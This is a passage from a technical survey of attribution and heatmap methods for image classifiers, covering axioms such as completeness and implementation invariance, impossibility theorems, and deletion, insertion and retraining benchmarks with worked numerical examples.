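which is −1 for γ = 0, zero for γ = 1 and close to 0.2 for very large γ. The sign of b's relevance therefore depends on a setting that the user chooses.

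*Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) reports that larger values of γ brought LRP closer to Shapley values in practice. A pixel's Shapley value is the change in score when it is added to the baseline, averaged over all orders of adding the pixels. But in this network, the Shapley values are 2 and −1, so raising γ moves LRP away from them.

### When either pixel is enough

The methods separate more clearly in a network whose score stops rising:

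S = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

The score equals a + b until that sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1. For an image with a = b = 1, the ReLU is inactive and the gradient is zero. Gradient times input and basic LRP both assign zero to the pixels, and LRP assigns the whole score to the constant 1, which is a bias. For integrated gradients from zero, the slope for both pixels is 1 along the first half of the path and zero along the second half, so each receives 0.5. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) calls this problem with plain gradients saturation.

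| Method (values for a, b) | ReLU(2a + b) − ReLU(a + 2b) | 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Gradient times input | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Basic LRP | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Single-pixel deletion | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 2, −1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT from zero | 2, −1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

A mask search has to remove both pixels to destroy the score, but it can preserve the score by keeping either one, as with the two identical wheels described earlier. Activation maximisation with a penalty of 0.5 times the sum of squared pixel values returns an image with both pixels at 0.5, the least bright image that reaches the full score. Integrated gradients also assigns 0.5 to each pixel, but as a share of the score rather than a brightness level.

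Two zeros could mislead someone into thinking that the network ignores both pixels, while two values of 0.5 could suggest that blacking out one pixel would halve the score, when it would change nothing. Ancona and colleagues proved a general form of this problem using a property called sensitivity-n, which requires the attributions of any n pixels to sum to the drop in score when those pixels are removed. None of the methods they studied can satisfy it for every n unless the model is linear, because one number per pixel cannot describe how pixels work together. In the saturated network, removing either pixel alone leaves the score unchanged, so both attributions would have to be zero. But removing both lowers the score by 1, so they would also have to sum to 1.

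### Completeness and implementation invariance

If methods must disagree, one way to choose between them is to decide which requirements an explanation has to meet. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT are both designed to satisfy completeness, the requirement that the attributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to both the size and the sign of an attribution. Integrated gradients always satisfies it, but Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT can fail to do so when a network multiplies two neurons' outputs.

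Implementation invariance requires a method to give identical attributions for two networks that produce the same output for every input. Sundararajan and colleagues tested it with a pair of small networks:

P = ReLU(ReLU(a) − 1 − ReLU(b))

Q = ReLU(ReLU(a − 1) − ReLU(b))

The expressions inside the outer ReLUs differ only when a is below 1, and then both scores are zero anyway. P and Q are therefore the same function, and both score 1 for an image with a = 3 and b = 1. The attributions are:

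| Method (values for a, b) | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT from zero | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| Basic LRP, bias in the denominator | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Basic LRP, bias left out | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |

Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that LRP and DeepLIFT violate implementation invariance. For basic LRP, this depends on whether the rule's denominator includes the bias. If it does, the rule equals gradient times input and is just as invariant, but its values sum to 2 instead of 1. Leaving the bias out makes the values sum to 1, but the rule is then no longer invariant. In this table, only integrated gradients is invariant and has values with the correct sum.

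Rules that treat positive and negative contributions differently can violate invariance even without biases. The network with two ReLUs that computes a − b gave 0.8 and 0.2 under the positive-only rule. A network that computes a − b in one weighted sum has the same score for every possible image, but the rule would give all the credit to a. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation also fail in network P, where they always give b zero because the signal reaching its ReLU is negative, although brightening b from 0 to 2 lowers the score from 2 to 0 when a is 3.

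Input-optimisation methods are implementation invariant if their objective depends only on the network's outputs. The best mask in Fong and Vedaldi's deletion game would be the same for P and Q, although a search might not find it. Wagner and colleagues' defence against artefacts removes this guarantee because it restricts individual neurons.

Sundararajan and colleagues argue for invariance because training may reach either of two sets of weights for the same function, depending on where it starts, and they think explanations should not depend on the starting point. That is a good reason if the question is how the score depends on the pixels. But someone who wants to know how a particular network arrives at its score may want different explanations for P and Q, which compute it differently, and an invariant method cannot provide them.

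Completeness and invariance come close to singling out integrated gradients, but only with extra conditions. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, where pixels correspond to participants sharing a project's cost. The theorem adds two requirements. A pixel that never affects the score must receive zero, and the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks must be the same weighted sum of their separate attributions. The methods that meet all four requirements accumulate gradients along paths from the baseline to the image. Among single paths, only the straight line, which integrated gradients uses, always treats interchangeable pixels equally.

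Averages over several paths, such as Shapley values, can also meet all these conditions. Suppose the score is the smaller of two pixel values, 1 and 3, and the baseline is black. Integrated gradients gives the whole score of 1 to the darker pixel, because its value is the smaller one all along the path. The Shapley values are 0.5 each, because the score stays at 0 when only one pixel changes from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective.

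### Explanations as local approximations

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) describes eight methods as different ways of fitting a linear function to a network. Each method defines a set of altered versions of the image, called a neighbourhood, and fits the linear function to imitate the network as closely as possible on that set. The slopes of the function are the attributions.

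| Method | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The image with vanishingly faint noise |
| SmoothGrad, C-LIME | The image with stronger noise |
| Gradient times input | The image dimmed very slightly |
| Integrated gradients from zero | The image dimmed by any amount, down to black |
| Single-pixel deletion | The image with one pixel set to zero |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | The image with random sets of pixels set to zero |

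LIME fits a linear function to the classifier's scores for copies of an image with parts hidden, and C-LIME does the same for copies with added noise. KernelSHAP weights the partly hidden copies so that the fitted coefficients are Shapley values.

The gradient-based methods fit slopes instead of scores. SmoothGrad, for instance, gives the set of slopes with the smallest average squared distance from the network's gradients at the noisy images. This set is the average gradient, because the average of any set of numbers minimises the average squared distance to them. The methods that use dimmed images fit how the score changes with the amount of dimming. A bright pixel changes more than a dark one when the whole image dims, so these methods multiply by the pixel's value.

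Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least as large as the best linear function's largest error over all images. They prove this by taking the image on which the explanation does worst and building a neighbourhood along the line leading to it.

In the saturated network, the gradient at a = b = 1 corresponds to a constant score of 1. This is exact wherever a + b is at least 1, but wrong by 1 for a black image. With pixels between 0 and 1, the best linear function for all images is 0.25 + 0.5 × (a + b), which is still wrong by 0.25 for some of them. We can therefore say which heatmap is best only after choosing the image changes whose effects it should predict.

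The theorem does not help with that choice, so Han and colleagues add the principle that an explanation of a linear network should recover its weights. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad do this, while integrated gradients and gradient times input return each weight multiplied by its input. For continuous data, Han and colleagues recommend the first two methods, or the other two with the multiplication removed. But this recommendation assumes that the user is asking about slopes. In the investment example, multiplying by the input gives the correct account of where the $115,000 comes from.

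The experiments used tables of numbers instead of images, such as health and economic data for predicting life expectancy. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when noise was added to the features that each method ranked as least important. Integrated gradients, gradient times input and the methods that delete features did best when those features were replaced with zero. The results of any deletion test may therefore depend on how it alters the features.

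Han and colleagues leave out saturation-resistant DeepLIFT, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and LRP. They exclude LRP because its results can depend on the implementation, but this reason does not apply to LRP's basic rule in a ReLU network when the rule's denominator includes the biases. That version equals gradient times input, so it belongs in the table. Saliency maps should stay out of the table because they discard the gradient's sign, and a linear function with only positive slopes cannot match a network with negative ones.

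### What a complete attribution cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for any method that is both complete and linear, a positive attribution does not reliably mean that brightening the pixel would raise the score, and an attribution of zero does not reliably mean that the network ignores the pixel. Linear here means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one per pixel, each pixel receives the attribution it would get if its function were the whole score. Integrated gradients is both complete and linear, as is SHAP, which computes Shapley values relative to a set of baseline images.

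Suppose an image has a single pixel with brightness 0.8, and the baseline is black. In one network, the score rises from 0 at black to 0.9 at a brightness of 0.7, then to 1.0 at 0.8. In another, it rises from 0 at black to 1.1 at 0.7, then falls to 1.0 at 0.8. Completeness forces the attribution to be 1 in both networks, so the attribution cannot show whether the score rises or falls as the brightness varies between 0.7 and 0.9.

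Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this construction to any number of pixels. For any behaviour of the score near the image and any attribution value, they can build a model that has both. A user who sees only the attribution therefore cannot be sure of telling rising scores from falling ones any better than someone who ignores it. For example, if the user's method recognises at least 70% of rising cases for every model, it cannot be guaranteed to recognise more than 30% of falling cases. The same holds for deciding whether the score depends on the pixel at all.

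The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question, which is true of a black baseline unless the pixel is itself nearly black. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that bend in suitable places. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but those without biases do not. With a single positive pixel, the score of a network without biases is a straight line through zero, so its attribution does show whether the score is rising. The theorem therefore does not apply to networks without biases, which are the ones in which integrated gradients and gradient times input are guaranteed to agree.

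Bilodeau and colleagues prove that an attribution method can satisfy both of the theorem's requirements without being informative about small changes to the image. They also prove that the plain gradient can be reliably informative about such changes if they are small enough, because it does not depend on a distant baseline. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is misleading because integrated gradients satisfies both.

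The theorem concerns the worst case, so a method that fails on some possible network might still work on nearly all trained ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten convolutional networks on each of three image collections (handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and small colour photographs). For 20 test images per collection, they varied individual pixels by up to 10% of their range and recorded how the output changed. They checked whether the attributions predicted the direction of the change and which pixels had an unusually large effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing, but so did the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME. On tables of numbers, the last three sometimes did much better.

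These results count against reading single pixels from a heatmap. They are weaker evidence against the usual practice of looking for bright regions, because one pixel has very little effect on most image classifiers. When Bilodeau and colleagues tried changes smaller than 1% of the range, the output sometimes did not change within the computer's numerical precision. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but the experiment did not test them.

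Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the network directly instead. To find out whether a watermark affects the score, a program can try many versions of the watermark's pixels and report an effect if the output changes enough. This test never reports an effect that does not exist, and its chance of missing a real one shrinks with every attempt, provided there is a known limit on how quickly the output can change. For a ten-pixel watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a change of more than 1% in the output with over 90% probability. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the test is impractical for a whole photograph. Mask optimisation also queries the network and needs far fewer runs, but Bilodeau and colleagues know of no proof of when it is reliable.

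### What remains open for trained networks

Trained networks are a small part of the set that these theorems cover, and the proofs do not show whether those networks are typical of it. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that, without assumptions about the model, common explanations reveal nothing about it beyond its prediction. They become informative if the user already knows that the model is simple, or that small changes to the input have limited effects. The paper conjectures that a model can have useful local explanations for every input only if it is simple.

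Researchers have to measure how simple a trained network is near a photograph. In experiments by Ancona and colleagues, a shallow network that classified film reviews was so close to linear that all five methods they compared agreed. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT also gave very similar results on their image classifiers, although no theorem guarantees this in networks with biases. But on Inception V3, a deep network trained on ImageNet, the gradient-based methods often failed to predict even whether removing pixels would raise or lower the score.

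## Deletion and insertion experiments

Deletion tests remove regions from a photograph in the order a heatmap ranks them. If the heatmap has found the regions that most affect the network's score, the score should fall quickly. The tests require no human judgement and work for any method that ranks regions, so researchers often use them to compare methods.

### From a falling score to a number

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, summarise the fall as the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

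AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) × sum over k from 0 to L of (original score − score after k removals)

L is the number of removals, and the result is averaged over all the test photographs. For example, two heatmaps of the same photograph might rank three regions differently:

| | Original | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.425 |
| Heatmap B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.275 |

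For heatmap A, the drops are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, which average 0.425. By the end, the same three regions are missing from the image for both heatmaps and the scores are equal, so A's advantage comes entirely from the order of removal.

An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and adds the highest-ranked regions first, so the score should rise quickly. Petsiuk and others popularised the deletion and insertion tests in 2018. Studies usually report the area under each curve, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion, and many subtract one from the other. If both tests use the same baseline, inserting the highest-ranked regions first produces the same pictures, in reverse order, as deleting the lowest-ranked regions first.

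These tests use only the rank order of the regions, not their attribution values. In the network from the previous section, where either of two pixels was enough, the score stays at 1 after one pixel is removed and falls to 0 after both are, whichever is removed first. The test therefore cannot distinguish integrated gradients, which gives each pixel 0.5, from gradient times input, which gives each pixel zero.

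The choice of baseline can reverse the result. In the original two-pixel network (left 0.2, right 1.0), the saliency map ranks the left pixel first and basic LRP ranks the right pixel first.

| Ranking | Scores, black baseline | AOPC | Scores, white baseline | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left first (saliency) | 1.6, 1.0, 0 | 0.73 | 1.6, 8, 8 | −4.27 |
| Right first (LRP) | 1.6, 2.2, 0 | 0.33 | 1.6, 1.6, 8 | −2.13 |

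The saliency map wins with black and LRP wins with white, although neither the network nor the heatmaps have changed.

### The first large comparison

Bach and colleagues tested LRP by flipping the pixels of black-and-white digits. Samek and colleagues extended the idea to colour photographs, using three sets of 5,040 images. One set came from ImageNet, and the other two came from MIT Places and SUN397 and showed scenes such as rooms and landscapes. They used the same classifier, trained on MIT Places, for both sets of scenes.

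For each photograph, they replaced the 100 highest-ranked squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random noise, one after another, altering 15.7% of the picture. They repeated the procedure ten times to reduce the effect of any one noise sample. They chose noise because they considered a region relevant if replacing it with arbitrary content lowered the score.

LRP had the largest AOPC on all three datasets, followed by deconvolution and then sensitivity analysis. LRP's epsilon rule did slightly better than its alpha-beta rule. Sensitivity analysis did worse than removing squares in a random order on SUN397, but did better than random on MIT Places, at least initially. Samek and colleagues suggest that the SUN397 photographs differed from the classifier's training data, so its gradients were poorly trained for those images.

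All five researchers had also helped to invent LRP. They reused the LRP settings from their earlier paper without tuning them for this test, and argued that because the test does not rely on conservation, it did not favour LRP. But the comparison was also uneven in how it handled signs. Their LRP heatmaps kept the sign of the relevance, so evidence against the class came last, whereas their sensitivity and deconvolution heatmaps discarded signs and could rank a square first even if replacing it was likely to raise the score.

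The comparison also left out gradient times input, although one LRP version came close to it by using an epsilon of only 0.01. The experiment is therefore good evidence that shares of the score predict the effect of deletion better than gradient size does, but weaker evidence that computing those shares requires LRP.

Samek and colleagues also compared the file sizes of the compressed heatmaps. LRP's files were the smallest, averaging about 154 kilobytes, compared with roughly 180 for sensitivity analysis. Smaller files indicate tidier heatmaps, but not necessarily more accurate ones.

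In a final experiment, they tracked a small network during training and found that AOPC tended to rise with accuracy. AOPC therefore depends on the network as well as the heatmap, so a higher value on one network than on another does not mean that the method explains the first network better.

### Pictures the network has never seen

Replacing squares with noise produces an image unlike the network's training data (off-distribution), so the score may fall for that reason rather than because evidence is missing. Researchers have tried to separate these effects by retraining the network, tuning it to tolerate gaps, or filling the gaps more naturally.

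Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ROAR replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test photograph with an average colour, then trains a new network on the altered training set and measures its accuracy on the altered test set. Because the new network was trained on photographs with replaced pixels, any loss of accuracy should reflect lost information.

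Retraining the network on the patched images makes a large difference to its accuracy. A retrained ResNet-50 still classified about 64% of ImageNet test photographs correctly with 90% of their pixels removed at random, compared with 77% of intact photographs. Under ROAR, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than a random ranking of pixels, and ordinary SmoothGrad did not improve on this. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, uses their variance.

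However, ROAR measures how much information remains for a new network, while the heatmap was meant to explain the original one. Suppose the original network recognises cars only by their front wheels, and the heatmap correctly shows this. After ROAR removes the front wheels, the new network can learn to use the rear ones. Its accuracy then barely falls, so the correct heatmap scores poorly.

Retraining also lets the new network learn the class from the shape of the removed area. If the pixels removed from every picture of a bird form a bird shape, the network can learn to recognise the outline. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) analysed this leakage in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* and found that it strongly affected results. Their alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), avoids retraining by keeping the original network, which saves up to 99% of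 the computation. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the edges of the gap harder to detect.

ROAD's filling works best for small or scattered gaps. In the middle of a large gap, it can produce only a smooth blend of the surrounding colours, and photographs seldom contain such a featureless patch inside an object such as a dog. The network may respond to the blend as a feature, so ROAD reduces the off-distribution problem without removing it.

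Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) propose a compromise in *F-Fidelity*. They briefly fine-tune the network on images with randomly placed gaps. Because these gaps do not depend on any heatmap, they cannot reveal a heatmap's shapes to the network. During the test, they remove only a random subset of the highest-ranked pixels, so that the gaps stay about as large as those used in fine-tuning.

F-Fidelity was itself tested on existing heatmaps that had been degraded by increasing amounts. A good test should rank the original heatmap first and the most degraded one last, and F-Fidelity recovered this order more reliably than earlier tests, including ROAR. Recovering the order is a sensible minimum requirement, but it assumes that the original heatmap was at least partly right. A test could meet it and still misjudge which of two explanation methods is better.

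In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) also tune the network, but they delete only one patch at a time. They check whether deleting the patches with the highest attributions causes the largest drops in score. Among 23 attribution methods, those for networks designed to be explainable did better than those for standard networks. Signed attributions also did better than earlier work had suggested, so discarding signs may have disadvantaged some methods in older comparisons.

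Deleting one patch at a time keeps the images close to normal, but it misses redundant evidence. If the network needs only one of two wheels, deleting either barely changes its output, so a heatmap that credits both scores lower. Both tuning procedures also change the network slightly, so researchers have to assume that it still uses the same evidence as the original.

### Unreliable rulers

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) examined the tests themselves in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They found that researchers calculated supposedly identical measures in different ways, for instance by replacing pixels with an average colour or with random values, and that these choices significantly affected the results.

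Tomsett and colleagues then borrowed methods that psychologists use to check questionnaires and examiners. When several examiners mark the same essays, their marks are useful only if they roughly agree on which essays are better. In the same way, the study checked whether the heatmap methods ranked in a similar order on each photograph. The order often differed, so a method with the best average could be a poor choice for a particular picture. Different measures of faithfulness also gave inconsistent results, which suggests that they do not all measure one underlying quality.

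The disagreement between measures fits the no-free-lunch theorem by Han and colleagues, since noise, blur and black squares change the image in different ways. But the disagreement between photographs matters more in practice, because people usually use a heatmap to understand a single photograph.

### Recent results on convolutional networks

Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, compared many methods on VGG16 and ResNet18 using 566 test photographs. The methods included existing ones and their own new ones, which split a network into two parts and subtract one from the other. They used two deletion tests, pixel flipping and selectivity. Pixel flipping replaces 112 pixels at a time with the image's average colour and measures the area of the drop in score, here over the first 20% of pixels. Selectivity changes pixels more smoothly, and a lower value indicates a faster drop.

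| Method | Pixel flipping, VGG16 (higher is better) | Selectivity, VGG16 (lower is better) | Pixel flipping, ResNet18 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM, best layer for this test | 2.474 | 2.792 | 1.428 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2.302 | 3.276 | 1.757 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 1.918 | 3.189 | 1.737 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.851 | 4.838 | 1.226 |
| Random heatmap | 1.585 | 3.570 | 1.067 |
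| Grad-CAM++ (VGG16), Grad-CAM (ResNet18) | 1.245 | 5.955 | 0.829 |
| Occlusion | 1.217 | 5.214 | 1.030 |

Occlusion slides a patch over the picture and records how much the score falls at each position. Although it measures the effect of deletion directly, it did worse than a random heatmap in all three columns. So did Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++. Zimmermann and Loho's version of LRP scored 1.473 in pixel flipping on VGG16, also worse than random.

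These results probably reflect the test more than the methods. With a random heatmap, the test scatters small dots of average colour over the whole picture, which disrupts fine texture everywhere. With Grad-CAM++, it removes one compact area and leaves the rest intact. If a network is sensitive to fine patterns, the dots may do more damage even though they hide less of the object. A random heatmap contains no information about the network, so a test that gives it a good result is partly measuring the pattern of removal.

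The two tests can also give conflicting results. Integrated gradients beat the random heatmap in pixel flipping on VGG16, but did clearly worse than it in selectivity. LRP and guided backpropagation beat the random heatmap in both tests on both networks. Guided backpropagation's strong results conflict with randomisation tests, which suggest that its heatmaps depend little on what the network has learned.

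Some of the differences come from the settings. Zimmermann and Loho chose the best layer for LayerCAM, guided backpropagation and LRP using 50 other photographs and the same kinds of tests, but made no such choice for integrated gradients. Ending LRP's backward pass at a middle layer of VGG16 instead of at the pixels raised its pixel-flipping result from 1.918 to 2.255, which is more than the difference between LRP and integrated gradients. They also discarded the signs of the scores for integrated gradients and for occlusion on VGG16. This may have worsened those methods' results, but occlusion still scored just below random on ResNet18, where they kept the signs.

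### Thirteen methods on eight networks

In August 2026, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues ran a broader benchmark in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, applying 13 methods to ResNet-50 and seven transformer-based networks, with the same 1,000 photographs throughout. One of their measures, faithfulness correlation, alters random sets of 224 features, less than half a percent of the picture, and tests whether altering sets with larger total attributions changes the output more.

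Faithfulness correlation did not separate the methods. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, but the averages for all combinations of method and network lay between −0.072 and 0.085. A statistical test of whether some methods consistently ranked above others gave p = 0.57, so differences at least this large would occur more than half the time even if the methods were equally good.

There are good reasons to think the measure is at fault. Nishankar and colleagues used only 20 random sets per photograph, although the software's default is 100. The correlation between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers varies by about 0.23 from sample to sample, and the results varied by the same amount between photographs. They also discarded the signs of all attributions first, although removing evidence for the class and evidence against it should move the score in opposite directions. They limit their conclusion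 to this standard configuration and leave other settings to future work.

A second measure removes 448 features at a time in the heatmap's order. Its result was borderline, with p = 0.055 after correction for the number of tests. Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50 but −0.093 on MaxViT-S, a transformer. This would mean that its rankings were useful on ResNet-50 and slightly misleading on MaxViT-S.

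The benchmark separated the methods more clearly by localisation, which it measured by whether each method's brightest pixel fell inside a box around the object. But the ranking of methods on one network only weakly predicted their ranking on another, with an average correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Grad-CAM's brightest pixel fell inside the box in 98% of photographs on ResNet-50 but only 55% on EfficientViT-B2, where a random point would have done so in about 61%.

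Even the high scores were less impressive than they looked, because the boxes were large and central. When Nishankar and colleagues instead measured how much of the heatmap fell within the object's exact outline, no method exceeded 60% on any network, while an evenly spread heatmap would have scored 18%. Neither measure shows whether the network used the object, but the low correlation suggests that a method's success on one network is a poor reason to choose it for another.

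The benchmark includes no input-optimisation methods, so it provides no evidence about learned masks. It also leaves out deconvolution, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT. The only propagation-based method is AttnLRP, which ran on one network, ViT-B/16, and was not part of the significance tests. Nishankar and colleagues explain that a standard LRP program could not run on any of their networks, and that AttnLRP's software had no suitable rules for the newer kinds of attention. The benchmark therefore mainly compares gradient-based methods with methods that hide parts of the picture.

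### Certified heatmaps

Noise too faint to see can change a heatmap. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) developed a guarantee against this in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*. Their procedure computes heatmaps for many noisy copies of a photograph and labels the highest-ranked pixels in each as important. If a large enough share of the heatmaps give a pixel the same label, a theorem guarantees that no change to the photograph below a certain size can alter that majority label. They applied the procedure to 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet networks.

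The certificate guarantees that a heatmap is stable, but a stable heatmap may still be unfaithful. A method that always highlighted the centre of the picture would receive a perfect certificate, so Anani and colleagues measured faithfulness separately. Attention rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights across its layers, is a more realistic example. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, it was the most stable of the 13 methods on ViT-B/16 but had the lowest result when they removed features in order.

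### Heatmaps that optimise the test

Several methods from 2026 optimise the insertion and deletion curves directly. They resemble mask optimisation, but instead of a single mask, they search for an order in which to remove or add every region.

Gu and colleagues extend their search for fixed-size sets of regions to rank all 64 regions of a photograph. Greedy search, an existing approach, repeatedly adds the region that raises the score most. Their method ranks the regions in the best set first, then ranks the rest greedily. They report that greedy search already performed much better than the gradient-based and other non-search methods they compared on a large vision transformer. Their method raised the insertion result on that network from 0.843 with greedy search to 0.868.

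On ResNet-101, the insertion result rose from 0.841 to 0.848, but the deletion result worsened from 0.130 to 0.142. This can happen because the search favours only regions that keep the score high, not regions whose removal sharply lowers it. In another experiment, on 100 photographs, the search began with randomly chosen regions and then continued greedily. The insertion results were about 0.826, compared with 0.839 for ordinary greedy search. Evidently, quite different orders of regions can produce almost equal curves, so a slightly better result is weak evidence that a method has found the right regions.

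Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, move the optimisation to a separate training stage. They train a second network to rank the pixels of any photograph from the classifier's internal activity. At each training step, they choose a random number k, keep the k highest-ranked pixels, replace the others and run the classifier. They then update the second network so that its ranking keeps the class probability high. Once trained, it ranks the pixels of a photograph in about 4 milliseconds.

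They tested this method, Ra-NEM, on 1,000 photographs and four classifiers. The results below are insertion minus deletion, averaged over the classifiers:

| Method | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.494 |
| RISE | 0.422 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.390 |
| Smooth mask of fixed area | 0.386 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.374 |
| Saliency map | 0.294 |

RISE averages many random masks, giving more weight to those that keep the score high. The smooth mask is a mask-optimisation method, a type that such comparisons rarely include. Møller and colleagues acknowledge that its result is hard to interpret because the method searches for the best 10% of the picture and does not rank the rest. They did not test LRP.

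Ra-NEM beat integrated gradients by 0.12 on average, but it came only fifth on VGG16, where RISE beat it by 0.139. Its lead over integrated gradients also depends on the baseline. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, the lead was 0.275 when black replaced the missing pixels in both tests and 0.101 when blur did. Ra-NEM was trained with black, blur and noise, the same three baselines used in the evaluation, while integrated gradients had no such training.

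Møller and colleagues also point out that any single ranking relies on the assumption that the best set of k regions is always contained in the best set of k + 1. Suppose region A alone scores 0.5, B or C alone scores 0.1, A with either of them scores 0.6, B and C together score 0.9, and all three together score 1.0. The best single region is A, but the best pair is B and C. Inserting the regions in the order A, B, C gives an average score of 0.70, compared with 0.67 for B, C, A, so the ranking with the best insertion result misses the best pair. Møller and colleagues consider the assumption unrealistic for many networks, though their method can still find a reasonable compromise.

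### Does winning the test show faithfulness?

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful evidence on this question in *Learn to Rank* because they test similar methods in several ways. They also train a second network to produce heatmaps. Sorting normally gives each pixel exactly one rank and has no useful gradient, so during training they replace it with a soft version in which a region can be partly first and partly second. They rank blocks of pixels of varying size and position instead of single pixels, because they warn that the second network could otherwise learn fine patterns that exploit weaknesses of the classifier.

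One competing method, MDA, optimises the deletion and insertion curves separately for each photograph. Another, TIS, removes groups of patches from a transformer and measures the effect, without optimising the curves. All the results below are for ViT-B/16. The first two columns give insertion minus deletion. ROAD uses a different scale, so ROAD results can be compared only with each other.

| Method | Average of three baselines, 50,000 photographs | MDA's test procedure, 5,000 photographs | ROAD, same 5,000 photographs |
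|---|---|---|---|
| Learn to Rank | 0.473 | 0.716 | 0.555 |
| MDA | 0.456 | 0.624 | 0.498 |
| TIS | 0.496 | 0.565 | 0.543 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.369 | 0.518 | Not reported |
| Grad-CAM | 0.212 | 0.496 | Not reported |

Learn to Rank beat integrated gradients by 0.104 in the first column and 0.198 in the second. Three extra optimisation steps on each photograph raised its results to 0.527 and 0.756. These margins are substantial, and the test photographs were not part of its training, so the rankings predict how the classifier responds when parts of new photographs disappear.

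But the margins depend heavily on the test. MDA beat TIS by 0.059 under its own procedure, which uses black for deletion and blur for insertion. When ROAD filled in the removed pixels in the same photographs, MDA lost to TIS by 0.045. Learn to Rank's lead over TIS also fell, from 0.151 to 0.012, although the different scales make the size of this fall hard to judge. MDA's reversal is clearer. Part of its advantage came from adapting to one way of removing pixels and did not carry over to another.

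When a method outperforms others on a test it optimised, the result is therefore weak evidence of general faithfulness, although it may be accurate for that kind of removal. Outperforming them on a test it did not optimise is better evidence. Learn to Rank did better than MDA by this standard, but ROAD is still a deletion test and shares many of the same assumptions.

A method can also have the better combined score but do worse on one of the two tests. On ConvNeXt, Learn to Rank had a higher combined score than Grad-CAM (0.417 compared with 0.352). It did far better on deletion, where lower is better (0.174 compared with 0.275), but worse on insertion (0.591 compared with 0.627).

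Another concern with a trained explainer is that the detail in its heatmaps may not come from the classifier. Learn to Rank processes the photograph with DINOv3, a large vision network that is separate from the classifier and stays fixed during training. The heatmaps closely match object outlines, which Schinagl and colleagues present as an advantage, but DINOv3 may supply those outlines whether or not the classifier uses them, just as a generator can add realistic detail to an ideal image of a class.

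Schinagl and colleagues also used an explainer trained for one transformer to explain another, without retraining it. On correctly classified photographs, it performed only slightly worse. The researchers suggest that accurate classifiers tend to rely on similar parts of objects, which is plausible. This result also means that a heatmap can do well in a deletion test even if its explainer never learned from the network being explained. The test would then reward general knowledge of where the important parts of objects are, and might miss cases where a classifier relies on something unusual.

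Researchers added a small white circle to every training photograph of sunglasses and continued training a classifier on them. Its accuracy on sunglasses with the circle rose to 100%. The explainer, which had learned from the original classifier, at first highlighted the usual features of sunglasses and not the circle. The heatmap shifted towards the circle over five optimisation steps using the altered classifier.

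## Experiments where the right answer is known

Researchers can also test heatmaps by adding a feature to the images, as Schinagl and colleagues did with the white circle on the sunglasses. They then know what the retrained classifier can rely on. Other researchers have built benchmarks on this idea. They design images in which the class depends on particular pixels, train a network, and measure how much of a heatmap falls on those pixels. The test images resemble the training images, which avoids the main problem with deletion tests. But the design only determines which pixels contain the class information, and the network may have learned to classify the images another way.

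These benchmarks compare gradient-based methods, propagation-based methods and a few methods that hide parts of the image. None of them includes activation maximisation or mask optimisation.

### Questions about rendered scenes

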